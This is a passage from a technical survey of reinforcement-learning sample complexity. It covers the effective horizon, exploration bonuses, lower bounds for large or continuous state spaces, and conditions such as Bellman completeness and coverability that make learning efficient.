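Here m is the smallest number that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy, and k is the lookahead that minimizes E. This E is different from 1/(1 − γ), which Chen and colleagues also call the effective horizon. In the worst case, finding the best policy in a deterministic environment takes about H·Aᴴ/2 transitions. Random exploration takes far fewer if E is much smaller than H.

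Random exploration can cope with late rewards as long as the agent gets partial credit for getting part of the way. In the original lock, E is about 50, the same as H. If every right button instead gave a reward of 1 immediately, pressing the right first button and then playing randomly would earn nearly 2 on average (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …), while pressing the wrong one would earn nothing. A few episodes would reveal the difference, so E would be small. E would be just as small if the agent received all those rewards at the end of the episode, because the totals would be the same.

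Real games lie between these extremes. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, Laidlaw and colleagues show that E is at most 10.2. GORP would then need at most about 2 × 10⁸ transitions, compared with 10²⁵ in the worst case. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

They also tested how well several formulas predict the number of transitions that PPO and DQN needed. One alternative formula uses the covering length L, the number of episodes in which random play has an even chance of trying every state-action pair at least once. Liu and Brunskill (2018) had studied properties of this kind in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* to explain when random exploration is enough.

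| Formula | Rank correlation with PPO | Rank correlation with DQN | Typical error for PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, H·Aᴴ/2 | 0.24 | 0.15 | factor of 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| Covering length, H·L | 0.35 | 0.27 | factor of 6 × 10⁶ |
| Optimistic exploration, SAH | 0.26 | 0.31 | factor of 20 |
| Effective horizon, H²Aᴱ | 0.81 | 0.74 | factor of 31 |

The formula for optimistic exploration gives numbers of about the right size but is a poor guide to which environments are harder. The effective horizon ranks them about as well as the results of PPO and DQN predict each other (0.77). It also correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed within 5 million steps for 86% of environments, compared with 61% for always guessing success.

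Designers often add intermediate rewards to make a task easier, but there is weaker evidence that the effect of these rewards on sample complexity can be predicted. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 77 such reward changes in the MiniGrid environments. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For DQN, an older formula that ignores rewards beyond a fixed number of steps reached 0.70.

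E has other limits. Calculating it requires a table of the whole environment, and anyone with that table can calculate the best policy directly, so E is better for explaining results than for planning a project. It also doesn't account for generalisation, the ability to use in one state what the agent learned in a similar one. And in an environment with no randomness, a learner only has to find one good sequence of actions, without needing a policy that can react to surprises.

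### The same test with random transitions

In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) repeated the study after adding randomness to the same 155 environments. Each step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action, whatever the agent chose. In more than half of the environments, acting greedily on the random policy's Q-function still earned at least 95% of the best possible return.

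GORP can't handle such environments, because it memorises a sequence of actions and relies on returning to exactly the same state. SQIRL, the algorithm that replaced it, also settles the policy one step at a time and plays at random from that step on. But instead of averaging repeated visits to one state, it trains a neural network to predict the total reward that will follow from any state and action. If one step of lookahead isn't enough, it trains the network again on targets made from the reward plus the best predicted value of the next state.

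The effective horizon E is also defined differently, by Aᴱ = Aᵏ/Δ². Here Δ is the smallest gap, over all states and steps, between the best and second-best action in the Q-function that k steps of lookahead produce. The factor 1/Δ² reflects the number of flips needed to tell two coins apart, as in the previous section. The number of samples SQIRL needs is proportional to Aᴱ and to a measure of how complex the network's functions are.

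Each algorithm had 5 million steps in each of the 155 environments:

| Algorithm | Environments solved |
|---|---|
| PPO | 96 |
| DQN | 76 |
| SQIRL | 69 |
| GORP | 26 |

SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those where both failed. Where both SQIRL and PPO succeeded, the numbers of steps they needed had a rank correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.48 between PPO and DQN. This supports the idea that deep algorithms succeed for the same reason SQIRL does, though not in every case, since PPO solved 27 more environments than SQIRL. SQIRL also benefited from a search for the best k and m in each environment, and it is not presented as a practical rival to PPO.

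*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) later gave the finding a theoretical interpretation. It studies policies that choose actions without accounting for the agent also choosing well later on. Acting greedily on the random policy's Q-function has the same flaw. In 140 randomly generated environments, this mismatch was larger where the estimated effective horizon was longer. The environments had only 4 to 122 states, so the result is weak evidence about video games.

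### Novelty bonuses

Some games, such as Atari's Montezuma's Revenge, resemble a combination lock. The player has to make a long series of correct moves before the first reward, and random exploration rarely gets that far. The usual remedy in deep learning is to add a bonus for novelty, so that the learner trains on r + η · b, where r is the real reward, b is the bonus and η is a weight that can shrink over time. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the bonus should fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings.

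The older designs, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews, differ in how they measure novelty. Count-based methods estimate how often the agent has seen something similar and give a bonus of one over the square root of that number, the same form as the UCB-VI bonus. Curiosity methods give a bonus for observations that a network predicted badly. Random network distillation trains one network to copy the outputs of another whose weights are random and fixed, and uses the copying error, which is large on unfamiliar images, as the bonus. Unlike the UCB-VI bonus, none of these comes with a proof that the value estimates stay above the true values.

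A curiosity-driven agent that earns a bonus for surprise may get stuck watching a television that shows static, because static is unpredictable. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) rewards learning progress instead, so the bonus disappears when predictions stop improving. On Montezuma's Revenge, the bonus decayed as the agent ran out of new things to see and jumped when it entered a new region after about 20 million steps.

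*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that maximizing an exploration bonus can lead an agent to learn less about its environment. In its example, a machine has an alarm that either rings once, at a moment the agent can't predict, or never rings. At the start, the agent chooses between two permanent modes. Inspection shows whether the alarm will ever ring and then switches the display off. Play keeps the display on, showing random digits and colours whose probabilities the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes, so inspecting gives it strictly more information. Yet every policy that maximizes a standard count-based bonus (over 64 or more steps) or a bonus for surprise skips the inspection.

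Rewarding changes in the agent's beliefs is better but not always enough, because some of these rewards favour learning a little in stages over learning everything at once. Viteri and colleagues prove that undiscounted total information gain ranks policies correctly when there are finitely many environments and the agent considers each of them possible. Their results apply to policies that maximise the bonus perfectly, and a network in training may behave differently.

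A bonus can also change which policy is best, because an agent may earn more by looking for novelty than by finishing the task. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) warns of this for E3B and NovelD, two bonuses that reward novelty within a single episode. Such bonuses have worked well in games that generate a new layout each time. The problem can be avoided by making the bonus the change in some score from one state to the next. The bonuses in an episode then add up to the end score minus the start score, so if the end score is fixed, the ranking of policies stays the same. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes a method, PBIM, that converts novelty bonuses to this form. Rewarding exploration has also been tried with language models, with less success. In *POPE* (2026), standard methods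 of this type made only a few hard problems solvable.

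## What happens when the number of states grows exponentially

Suppose an agent has to type a password of eight lowercase letters, one letter per step. It gets a reward of 1 if the whole password is right and 0 otherwise, with no other feedback. The state is what the agent has typed so far. There are 26⁸ possible passwords, about 2 × 10¹¹, and the agent can do no better than try them one after another.

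UCB-VI and similar algorithms need a number of episodes that is polynomial in the number of states S, but here S grows exponentially with the length of the password. Other methods avoid the factor of S but have other drawbacks. By the no-free-lunch theorem for reinforcement learning, no method can avoid all of these drawbacks without assumptions about the environment or the policy class.

### One reward at the end of a tree

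The password environment is a tree. Here is a smaller one with two actions, L and R, and three steps, with the reward shown at the end of each branch:

```
start ─┬─ L ─┬─ LL ─┬─ LLL  0
       │     │      └─ LLR  0
       │     └─ LR ─┬─ LRL  0
       │            └─ LRR  0
       └─ R ─┬─ RL ─┬─ RLL  0
             │      └─ RLR  1
             └─ RR ─┬─ RRL  0
                    └─ RRR  0
```

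Every action sequence ends in its own leaf, so there are Aᴴ leaves. An agent that tries LLL and gets no reward learns nothing about which of the other seven leaves holds the reward. An optimistic learner gives every untried leaf the value 1 and visits them one at a time. If the reward is at a random leaf, a learner that never repeats a sequence needs about Aᴴ/2 episodes on average, which explains the worst-case figure of H·Aᴴ/2 transitions in the previous section. Choosing actions at random takes only about twice as many episodes.

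The 50-room combination lock also has 2⁵⁰ button sequences, yet a systematic learner opens it within 51 episodes because it can observe when it falls into the pit. If the first button sends it there, the learner can rule out every sequence that starts with that button, which is half of the total. In the tree, a failed episode rules out only one sequence.

The lock turns into the tree if the pit looks exactly like the next room. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford, 2016) uses this construction to prove its lower bound. Each step has a good state and a bad state that look the same, so the environment has only 2H states, or 100 when H = 50. But the agent can't tell which of the two it is in. It can rely only on the list of buttons it has pressed, and after 50 steps there are 2⁵⁰ possible lists.

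In a noisy version of the problem, every action sequence gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except one that gives it with probability 1/2 + ε. With A actions and H steps there are Aᴴ sequences, and the learner must try each about 1/ε² times, just as it takes about 1/ε² flips to tell a slightly biased coin from a fair one. If the better sequence is chosen at random, a learner that has played Aᴴ/(72ε²) episodes identifies it with probability at most about 1/6. For two actions, 50 steps and ε = 0.1, that is 1.6 × 10¹⁵ episodes.

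A generative model lets the learner test all 100 buttons in the lock directly, but it helps very little in the tree. The learner can skip the walk and query the last move of any sequence, but there are still Aᴴ last moves to check.

In the form that Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) give in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, the theorem says that there is a policy class Π for which every learner, even with a generative model, needs at least about

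min(Aᴴ, |Π|, SA)/ε² samples,

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. A sample here is an episode, and rewards add up to at most 1 per episode. If Π contains one policy per leaf of the tree, the three quantities are nearly equal: |Π| is exactly Aᴴ, and SA is between one and two times Aᴴ.

### Three methods that match the bound

Each quantity in the minimum is also the cost of a simple method, up to logarithms and a factor of H.

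The simplest method is to run every policy for a number of episodes and keep the one with the highest average reward. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, running each of the |Π| policies for 2·log(2|Π|/δ)/ε² episodes brings every average within ε/2 of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ, regardless of the number of states. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, 50 policies take about 1,800 episodes each, or 92,000 in total. A million policies take only about 3,800 each, but nearly 4 billion in total.

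Another approach is to learn the full table. As the earlier sections showed, an online learner needs about SAH/ε² episodes on this reward scale. This number doesn't depend on the number of policies, and it grows linearly with the horizon rather than exponentially.

The last method is importance sampling. The learner chooses actions at random, then uses the recorded episodes to estimate how well each policy would have done. Suppose there are two actions and three steps, and the learner collects 800 episodes. At each step, the random action matches the one a given deterministic policy would choose half the time. All three actions match in about one episode in eight, so about 100 of the 800 episodes look exactly as if the agent had been following that policy. Their average reward estimates the policy's value. This still works when transitions are random, because the chance of a match is the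 same whichever state the agent reaches.

Written as a formula, the estimate from n episodes is

v̂(π) = (Aᴴ/n) · (the sum of the total rewards of all episodes that agree with π at every step)

The factor Aᴴ makes up for the episodes that count as zero because they disagree with the policy, so the estimate is right on average, but it is very noisy. An episode contributes Aᴴ times its reward with probability 1/Aᴴ, and 0 otherwise. The mean square of this contribution can be as large as (Aᴴ)² × 1/Aᴴ = Aᴴ, which also bounds its variance. An ordinary reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4. The number of episodes needed for precision ε is proportional to the variance, so importance sampling takes about Aᴴ/ε² episodes, of which about 1/ε² agree with each policy.

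One batch of random episodes can be used to evaluate every policy in the class, because the actions in each episode match those of many policies. The number of episodes needed therefore grows with the number of policies, |Π|, only through a factor of log|Π|.

With a generative model, the learner can also reuse samples across policies by building trees. From a starting state, it samples one next state for each action, then does the same from each of those states, for H steps. Any policy traces a path through this tree, so one tree of roughly Aᴴ transitions gives an ordinary, low-variance estimate of every policy's value. In *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL*, Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth (2025) analyse the plug-in method as an application of this technique, which connects the tree method to learning the full table.

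### Which cost is smallest

The table below compares three learning problems. In the first, an agent sees a picture of 100 by 100 black or white pixels and makes 20 decisions, each with 4 possible actions. Its policy is a small neural network with 1,000 weights, each of which can take 256 values. In the second, a robot has 400 states. The third is the same as the first, except that the learner only has to choose among 50 ready-made policies.

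| Problem (4 actions, 20 steps) | Aᴴ | Number of policies | SA | Cheapest method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, small network | 10¹² | 10²⁴⁰⁸ | 10³⁰¹¹ | random actions |
| Robot with 400 states, any policy | 10¹² | 10²⁴¹ | 1,600 | full table |
| Picture, 50 ready-made policies | 10¹² | 50 | 10³⁰¹¹ | try every policy |

For the small network, Aᴴ is by far the smallest of the three terms. With ε = 0.1, it gives about 10¹⁴ episodes, which would take three and a half years at a million episodes per second. Including the guarantee's log|Π| factor, which is about 5,500 here, raises the time to about 19,000 years. With 100 steps instead of 20, Aᴴ is still the smallest term, but it is about 10⁶⁰.

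### States that never come back

A huge state space causes another difficulty even when the horizon is short, because tabular methods rely on repeated visits to the same state. If N states are equally likely, the first repeat comes after about 1.25√N visits. That is over a billion visits for N = 2⁶⁰, and for the pictures above the number would have about 1,500 digits.

Until the agent repeats a state-action pair, UCB-VI gives the same bonus to every pair it has tried, and each of those pairs has only one nonzero entry in its row of the plug-in method's estimated transition table. One sample per pair does not give a reliable estimate of the transition probabilities, however many pairs the agent tries.

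This can happen in a simple environment. Suppose the office robot no longer knows its location and has only a camera. There are still five places, but no two photographs of the hallway are identical. Researchers call this a Block MDP, in which each of a few hidden situations produces observations from its own large set. An observation therefore always determines the situation, but the learner doesn't know which situation each observation belongs to. Tabular methods treat every photograph as a new place.

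A local simulator solves part of the problem. The robot can return to a photograph it has already seen, try each action a hundred times and average the results. But those averages don't tell it how to act on photographs it has never seen, and the final policy has to do that. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) proved in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that finding a near-best policy in a class can still take intractably many samples with a local simulator, even if the class contains an optimal policy. The environments in their lower bounds are all Block MDPs. Li explains that such proofs hide a known hard statistical problem inside the environment, such as learning a complicated rule for labelling observations.

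### Continuous states

A robot arm's joint angles can take infinitely many values, so the number of states S is infinite and the arm almost never returns to exactly the same state. But the arm usually behaves similarly at nearby angles, and a learner can use this. Suppose each state consists of d numbers between 0 and 1, and rewards and transition probabilities change only gradually as the state changes. Then the optimal Q-values also change gradually.

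The learner can divide the space into small cells with sides proportional to ε. Within a cell, the Q-values differ by at most about ε, so it can average over all the samples that fall there. It needs about 1/ε² samples per cell and there are about 1/εᵈ cells, which gives about ε^−(d+2) transitions in total. Shah and Xie (2018), in *Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors*, proved that no algorithm can do better in general, even when the environment is smooth in this sense. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the cost is:

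| Numbers per state (d) | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10³ | 8 × 10³ |
| 2 | 10⁴ | 2 × 10⁵ |
| 6 | 10⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 20 | 10²² | 4 × 10²⁸ |

Smoothness makes it possible to learn a problem with infinitely many states from a finite number of samples, but that number still grows exponentially with the dimension d. For a six-jointed robot arm, halving the allowed error ε requires 256 times as much data.

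Shah and Xie's algorithm needed about ε^−(d+3) transitions, because it starts collecting data from scratch after each round of updates. *Minimax Optimal Q Learning with Nearest Neighbors* (Zhao and Lai, 2023) reached the lower bound's rate by reusing old data. To estimate the value of an action in a new state, its method averages over the most similar states in which the agent took that action. Averaging over more of them reduces the noise but brings in states that are less similar. When the method learns while collecting data, it discards only the oldest data, gathered while its estimates were still poor.

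Their guarantee for learning from a fixed data set also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ) to the power d + 2, which is 10¹⁶ when d = 6 and γ = 0.99. The guarantee assumes that the agent tries every action and visits every region often enough. Both papers require accurate Q-values in every state, which is more than a good policy needs.

### What the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that no learner can succeed for every policy class and every environment with a number of samples polynomial in H, A, 1/ε and log|Π|. Any learner with that guarantee must rely on some assumption, such as a pattern that connects different states. Supervised learning has a no-free-lunch theorem too, but it works well in practice because the rules people want to learn are not arbitrary.

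The theorem is also consistent with some large classes needing few episodes. Jia and colleagues give an example with two actions, 0 and 1, in which each policy takes action 1 in one particular state and 0 everywhere else. If there are at least 2ᴴ states at each step, all three terms of the minimum are at least 2ᴴ, yet about H³/ε² episodes are enough.

The reason is that no policy in this class takes action 1 more than once per episode, which leaves only H + 1 possible action sequences. A learner that picks one of these sequences at random matches any given policy with probability 1/(H + 1), compared with 1/2ᴴ if it chose each action at random. With 50 steps, that is 1 in 51 instead of about 1 in 10¹⁵. Jia and colleagues build on this idea to define spanning capacity, which measures how many state-action pairs a class can reach.

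There is good evidence that real tasks don't look like passwords. In the environments that Laidlaw and colleagues studied, PPO typically needed far fewer transitions than the worst-case formula predicts. One reason, which Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) point to in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, is that what an agent learns in one state can apply to others. This doesn't happen in a tree, where knowing the value of one leaf doesn't help predict the value of another. But in Freeway, where the player has to cross a busy road, an agent that learns to avoid cars in one lane can use the same skill in the others, though a table would treat these as unrelated states.

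Researchers tested DQN with software that can show an agent the same environment either as a short list of numbers or as an image. The format made a large difference to how well DQN learned, often larger than the difference between environments that table-based measures rate as easy and hard. Those measures included the diameter, the time it takes to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect, and the gaps in value between the best action and the others. The number of states was the same in both versions, so it can't account for the effect.

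This makes the bound a weaker predictor, but theorists don't yet have a good replacement. Conserva and colleagues note that the eluder dimension, which measures how long a learner can keep being surprised by functions in a given class, can be exponentially large even for a shallow neural network. By that measure, ordinary games would be infeasible to learn. Another general measure, the decision-estimation coefficient, is too hard to compute for such games.

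The evidence from games has limits too. Laidlaw and colleagues shortened some episodes so that they could list every state, and PPO still failed in more than a third of the environments. Game designers also want people to be able to learn their games, so they tend to reward partial progress. People who choose passwords and encryption keys want them to be hard to guess, so an agent trying to guess one normally faces the worst case.

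## Structure that lets a learner generalise across states

A wrong guess at a password doesn't help with the next guess, but most experience is more useful. A robot that has learned to leave one kitchen can usually leave another. Theorists have tried to work out what must be true of the environment, and of the functions the learner uses, for such transfer to make the number of samples needed to learn independent of the number of states S.

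### Ten rooms behind a camera

In a Block MDP, the model from the previous section, a few hidden situations lie behind many observations. For example, a robot moves between ten rooms, has four actions and sees only camera images. Its next room and its reward depend only on its current room and action. A function called the decoder maps each image to its room.

A learner that knew the decoder could decode each photograph and keep a table with 10 × 4 = 40 rows per step. Without the decoder, the learner has to choose one from a set of candidates, such as all settings of a neural network, while it is still exploring.

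*The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) also considers a harder version, the exogenous Block MDP, where part of the scene changes independently of the robot's actions. Suppose every room has a window onto the same street. The traffic in one photograph helps to predict the traffic in the next, so a full description of the state has to include it. There may then be millions of hidden states, although only the ten rooms affect the reward. Ideally, the number of samples needed to learn would depend on the number of rooms and not on the traffic.

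### Realizability

Instead of a table, the learner now has a class F of candidate Q-functions. The most natural assumption is realizability, which here means that F contains the optimal Q-function. In the simplest case the class is linear. Each state-action pair comes with d known numbers, its features φ(s, a), and the optimal Q-function is a weighted sum of them:

Q(s, a) = φ₁(s, a)·θ₁ + … + φ_d(s, a)·θ_d

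The learner has to find only the d weights θ, however many states there are.

If Q were linear in d features and someone supplied noisy measurements of it at well-chosen state-action pairs, linear regression would need about d/ε² of them, or 1,000 for d = 10 and ε = 0.1. For years researchers did not know whether reinforcement learning with linear features could succeed with similarly few samples.

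### Exactly linear and still exponential

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that a learner can need exponentially many samples even when the optimal action-value function is linear in known features and the learner has a generative model. The number of samples is exponential in the feature dimension d or the horizon H, whichever gives the smaller number.

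Their proof uses the fact that the number of nearly perpendicular directions in d-dimensional space grows exponentially with d, even though only d directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another. If pairs of directions may have an inner product of up to 1/6 (it is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones), the space can hold at least e^(d/288) of them, which is about 10¹⁵ for d = 10,000.

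The construction then goes as follows:

1. Every action has its own direction, and these directions are nearly perpendicular. One hidden action is the best in every state, and the unknown weights θ point along its direction.
2. The states form a tree. The hidden action pays a reward immediately and ends the game. Other actions lead further down the tree and pay nothing until the last step.
3. At the last step, the other actions pay a random reward whose average depends on how closely their direction matches the hidden one. These averages are exponentially small.
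4. The advantage of the hidden action grows by a constant factor with each step back towards the start, where it is at least 1/4.

A learner can try to find the hidden action by luck, but there are exponentially many actions to try. Or it can measure the average rewards at the last step, which are too small to detect without exponentially many samples. Those rewards are the only source of randomness in the environment. Weisz and colleagues note that without any randomness, a known method falls short of the best policy in at most d episodes.

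The proof uses those tiny differences at the last step, so it doesn't cover the case where every wrong action is worse by a fixed amount. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) shows that in this case a learner can recognise the right actions from a few samples with a generative model, but not online.

They call their environment a leaking complete graph. It has m ordinary states, m actions and a game-over state. State i and action i share a direction vᵢ, and u is the direction of the hidden best action. Let p(i, j) = vᵢ·vⱼ + 1/3, which always lies between 1/6 and 1/2. Before the last step, the actions in state i work like this:

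| Action | Immediate reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| the hidden best action | vᵢ·u + 1/3 | game over |
| another action j | −p(i, j)/3 | state j with probability p(i, j), otherwise game over |
| action i itself | 1/8 | game over |

An agent that reaches state j can collect vⱼ·u + 1/3 there by taking the best action. Moving to j is therefore worth −p/3 + p·(vⱼ·u + 1/3) = p·(vⱼ·u), where p = p(i, j). The learner knows p and vⱼ, so the value is exactly linear in the unknown u. The best action is worth at least 1/24 more than any other.

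Until the agent takes the hidden action, the rewards and transitions don't depend on which action it is, except at the last step, where the rewards reveal u. But each move ends the episode with probability at least one half, so with H = 50 the agent reaches the last step at most once in 2⁴⁹ (about 6 × 10¹⁴) episodes on average. With a generative model, the learner can query the last step directly. Each query gives a linear equation in u, so about d well-chosen queries are enough to find u.

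This was a surprise because with a table, learning online costs hardly more than learning with a generative model.

Both constructions need exponentially many actions, and Wang and colleagues left open whether the problem becomes easy with few actions. In *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023) describe later lower bounds that are exponential even when the number of actions is polynomial in d, provided that the learner sees the features only of states it has sampled.

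### Errors that multiply

Regression needs labels, but a reinforcement learner never observes optimal Q-values, so it has to construct its own labels. A standard method is fitted Q-iteration, which Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2026) explain in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*. It starts at the last step by fitting a function to the observed rewards. It then works back to the first step, labelling each sampled transition with its reward plus the largest estimated value in the next state and fitting a function to those labels at each step.

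The labels at each step are computed from the fit at the next step, so they include its errors. With a table, these errors roughly add up, so an error of 0.001 per step comes to 0.02 over 20 steps. With d features, the error of a fit can be about √d times larger elsewhere than at the sampled state-action pairs, even if the learner chooses those pairs well. For d = 100, the error can grow tenfold, and if this happens at every step, an error of 0.001 reaches 1 in three steps.

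A learner can overcome this by starting with estimates precise enough to remain accurate after their errors multiply. Weisz and colleagues show that about H⁵d^(H+1)/ε² queries to a generative model suffice. For d = 100, H = 20 and ε = 0.1, this is about 3 × 10⁵⁰ queries.

### Bellman completeness

The multiplication stops if the class satisfies a stronger condition. The Bellman backup of a function f, written Tf, is what one step of the Bellman equations produces from it:

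(Tf)(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (the largest f(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

A function class is Bellman complete if, for every f it contains for step h + 1, it also contains Tf for step h, where T is the Bellman optimality operator. Completeness implies realizability, meaning that the class contains the optimal Q-function, because applying T repeatedly, starting from zero after the last step, produces that function.

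Under completeness, the target function of each regression lies in the class however wrong the estimate for the next step is, whereas realizability guarantees this only if that estimate is exactly right. According to Tkachuk and colleagues, completeness ensures that errors do not accumulate multiplicatively.

Adding functions to a class can destroy completeness, although it never destroys realizability. A class that contains only the optimal Q-function is complete, because backing up the optimal Q-function at one step gives the optimal Q-function at the step before. If we add a wrong function g for the last step, then to stay complete the class must also contain its backup Tg for the step before, the backup of Tg for the step before that, and so on back to the start. A wider network is thus more likely to contain the optimal Q-function, but it also contains more wrong functions whose backups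 it has to represent.

The Block MDP has a natural complete class. Photographs of the same room lead to the same next rooms with the same probabilities, so the backup of any function depends only on the room and the action. It is therefore enough for the class to include every function of the room and action under every candidate decoder, provided the true decoder is among the candidates. This construction no longer works when the photographs also show a street outside the window. If a function wrongly gives extra value to photographs with a red bus, its backup also depends on whether a bus is approaching. Xie and colleagues say it is unclear how to construct a complete class for every such problem.

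Completeness also helps with a problem called double sampling. To test whether a candidate f obeys the Bellman equations, a learner needs to compare f(s, a) with the average (Tf)(s, a), but it usually sees only one next state. Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability and f correctly predicts 0.5. Each sample then has a squared error of 0.25, although f is perfect. Where nothing is random, a prediction that is off by 0.4 has a squared error of only 0.16, so the learner can't tell randomness from error by squared error alone. It can instead find the function in the class that best fits the same labels and subtract that function's squared error. If the class contains Tf, the best fit is close to Tf, so its squared error is due almost entirely to randomness and the difference for a correct f is about 0.

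### Concentrability and coverability

Completeness is a property of the learner's function class and does not limit how many different states the agent may have to visit. For example, a table for the password problem is complete.

The measure of how far policies can spread comes from offline learning, where the learner has a fixed set of data and can't collect more. Let dₕ(s, a; π) be the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h, and let μₕ(s, a) be the share of the step-h data that comes from that pair. The concentrability of the data is

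C_conc(μ) = the largest dₕ(s, a; π) / μₕ(s, a), over all policies π in Π, steps h and pairs (s, a)

A C_conc of 5 means that no policy visits any state-action pair more than five times as often as the pair appears in the data. If the function class F is complete and Π contains all policies, fitted Q-iteration needs a number of samples polynomial in C_conc, H, 1/ε and log|F|, where |F| is the number of functions in F.

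Xie and colleagues define coverability as the best concentrability that any data could have:

C_cov = the smallest C_conc(μ), over all distributions μ

Suppose that at some step there are three state-action pairs and two policies:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Policy B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Larger of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Data from policy A alone have infinite concentrability, since they never include pair 3. Data spread evenly give each pair a share of 1/3, so the largest ratio is 0.5 / (1/3) = 1.5, and no other distribution gives a smaller one. The bottom row also adds up to 1.5. Xie and colleagues prove that coverability always equals the sum, over all pairs, of the highest probability with which any policy can reach that pair, at the step where this sum is largest.

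The sum makes coverability easy to estimate. In the password problem, each of the 26⁸ final choices has a policy that reaches it with certainty, so coverability is about 2 × 10¹¹. In the leaking graph, the agent can aim for any of the m states, so coverability is exponential in d. Linear realizability does not prevent this, because it restricts the values and not where the agent can go.

Whatever policy the camera robot follows, its probability of getting a particular kitchen photograph is the probability of being in the kitchen times that photograph's share of all kitchen photographs. The probability of getting the photograph and taking a given action is therefore at most that share. The shares sum to 1, so for each action, the greatest probabilities any policy can achieve for the kitchen photographs sum to at most 1. The same holds for every room, so with ten rooms and four actions, coverability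 is at most 40, however many photographs there are. Xie and colleagues show that the bound still holds when there is traffic outside the window.

### A cost that does not depend on S

If the class is complete and coverability is low, an online learner can succeed without knowing the ideal distribution μ. Xie and colleagues prove this for an existing algorithm, GOLF, which applies optimism to whole functions instead of individual states. Before each episode, GOLF discards the functions in F that clearly violate the Bellman equations on the data so far, using the subtraction described above. It then picks the remaining function that predicts the most reward from the starting state and acts greedily on it for the episode.

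If the function predicts too high a return, it must violate the Bellman equations somewhere along the policy's path, so, as with UCB-VI, the resulting data help to correct it. Low coverability limits how often this can happen, because the policies keep visiting the same state-action pairs. In the proof, a pair counts as new until the expected number of visits to it reaches C_cov · μ(s, a). Since μ sums to 1, visits to new pairs add at most 2C_cov in total to the regret at each step of the episode.

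If rewards total at most 1 per episode, the number of episodes needed is, up to further logarithms,

H² · C_cov · log|F| / ε²

The number of states does not appear in the bound. In the picture problem from the previous section, with 20 steps, 4 actions and a network of 1,000 weights, suppose the pictures show ten rooms and the network outputs Q-values. With ε = 0.1, the bound gives about 9 × 10⁹ episodes, or two and a half hours at a million per second, compared with 19,000 years for choosing actions at random and reweighting. The new figure relies on the network class being complete, which Steier notes is rarely possible to check in practice. Steier suggests a partial test, which is to fit value functions to data from a random policy and see whether their Bellman errors on fresh data grow with the horizon.

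Recent work also uses completeness and coverability. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) proves that under completeness, one version of the decision-estimation coefficient is at most proportional to C_cov · H. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) uses both assumptions to study learners that must also protect the privacy of the people in their data.

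### Which assumptions are enough

Coverability alone does not guarantee sample-efficient learning. Jia and colleagues point to environments with constant coverability where an online learner that searches only a class of policies, and assumes nothing about values, needs a number of samples exponential in the horizon H.

Xie and colleagues left open whether realizability and low coverability together are enough for online learning without completeness. Mhammedi and colleagues proved that they are enough when the learner has a local simulator. The learner can then return to a state and sample many next states from it, which lets it estimate each backup directly and avoid the double-sampling problem. This result also showed for the first time that exogenous Block MDPs are learnable in their general form.

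In offline learning, the number of samples needed can depend on how the data were recorded. Suppose the data cover every policy well and the Q-function of every policy is linear in the features. If the data consist of separate transitions, the number of samples may still have to grow with S. Whole episodes also show which states followed one another over several steps. Tkachuk and colleagues use this information in a method that needs about C³H⁷d³/ε² episodes, where C is the concentrability. This bound is polynomial but large, since H⁷ alone is over a billion for H = 20.

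Real data rarely cover every policy, and a weaker requirement is that they cover the best one. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves that this isn't enough, even if the function class is complete and contains the optimal Q-function. In the paper's example, the agent first chooses between two coins, one of which gives a reward slightly more often, by a margin Δ. The better coin leads to one large group of states and the other coin to a second group. At the end of the first group, a safe action gives a reward of 1. At the end of the second, the safe action gives 0, and there are two other actions, neither of which appears in the data, one giving 1 and the other −2.

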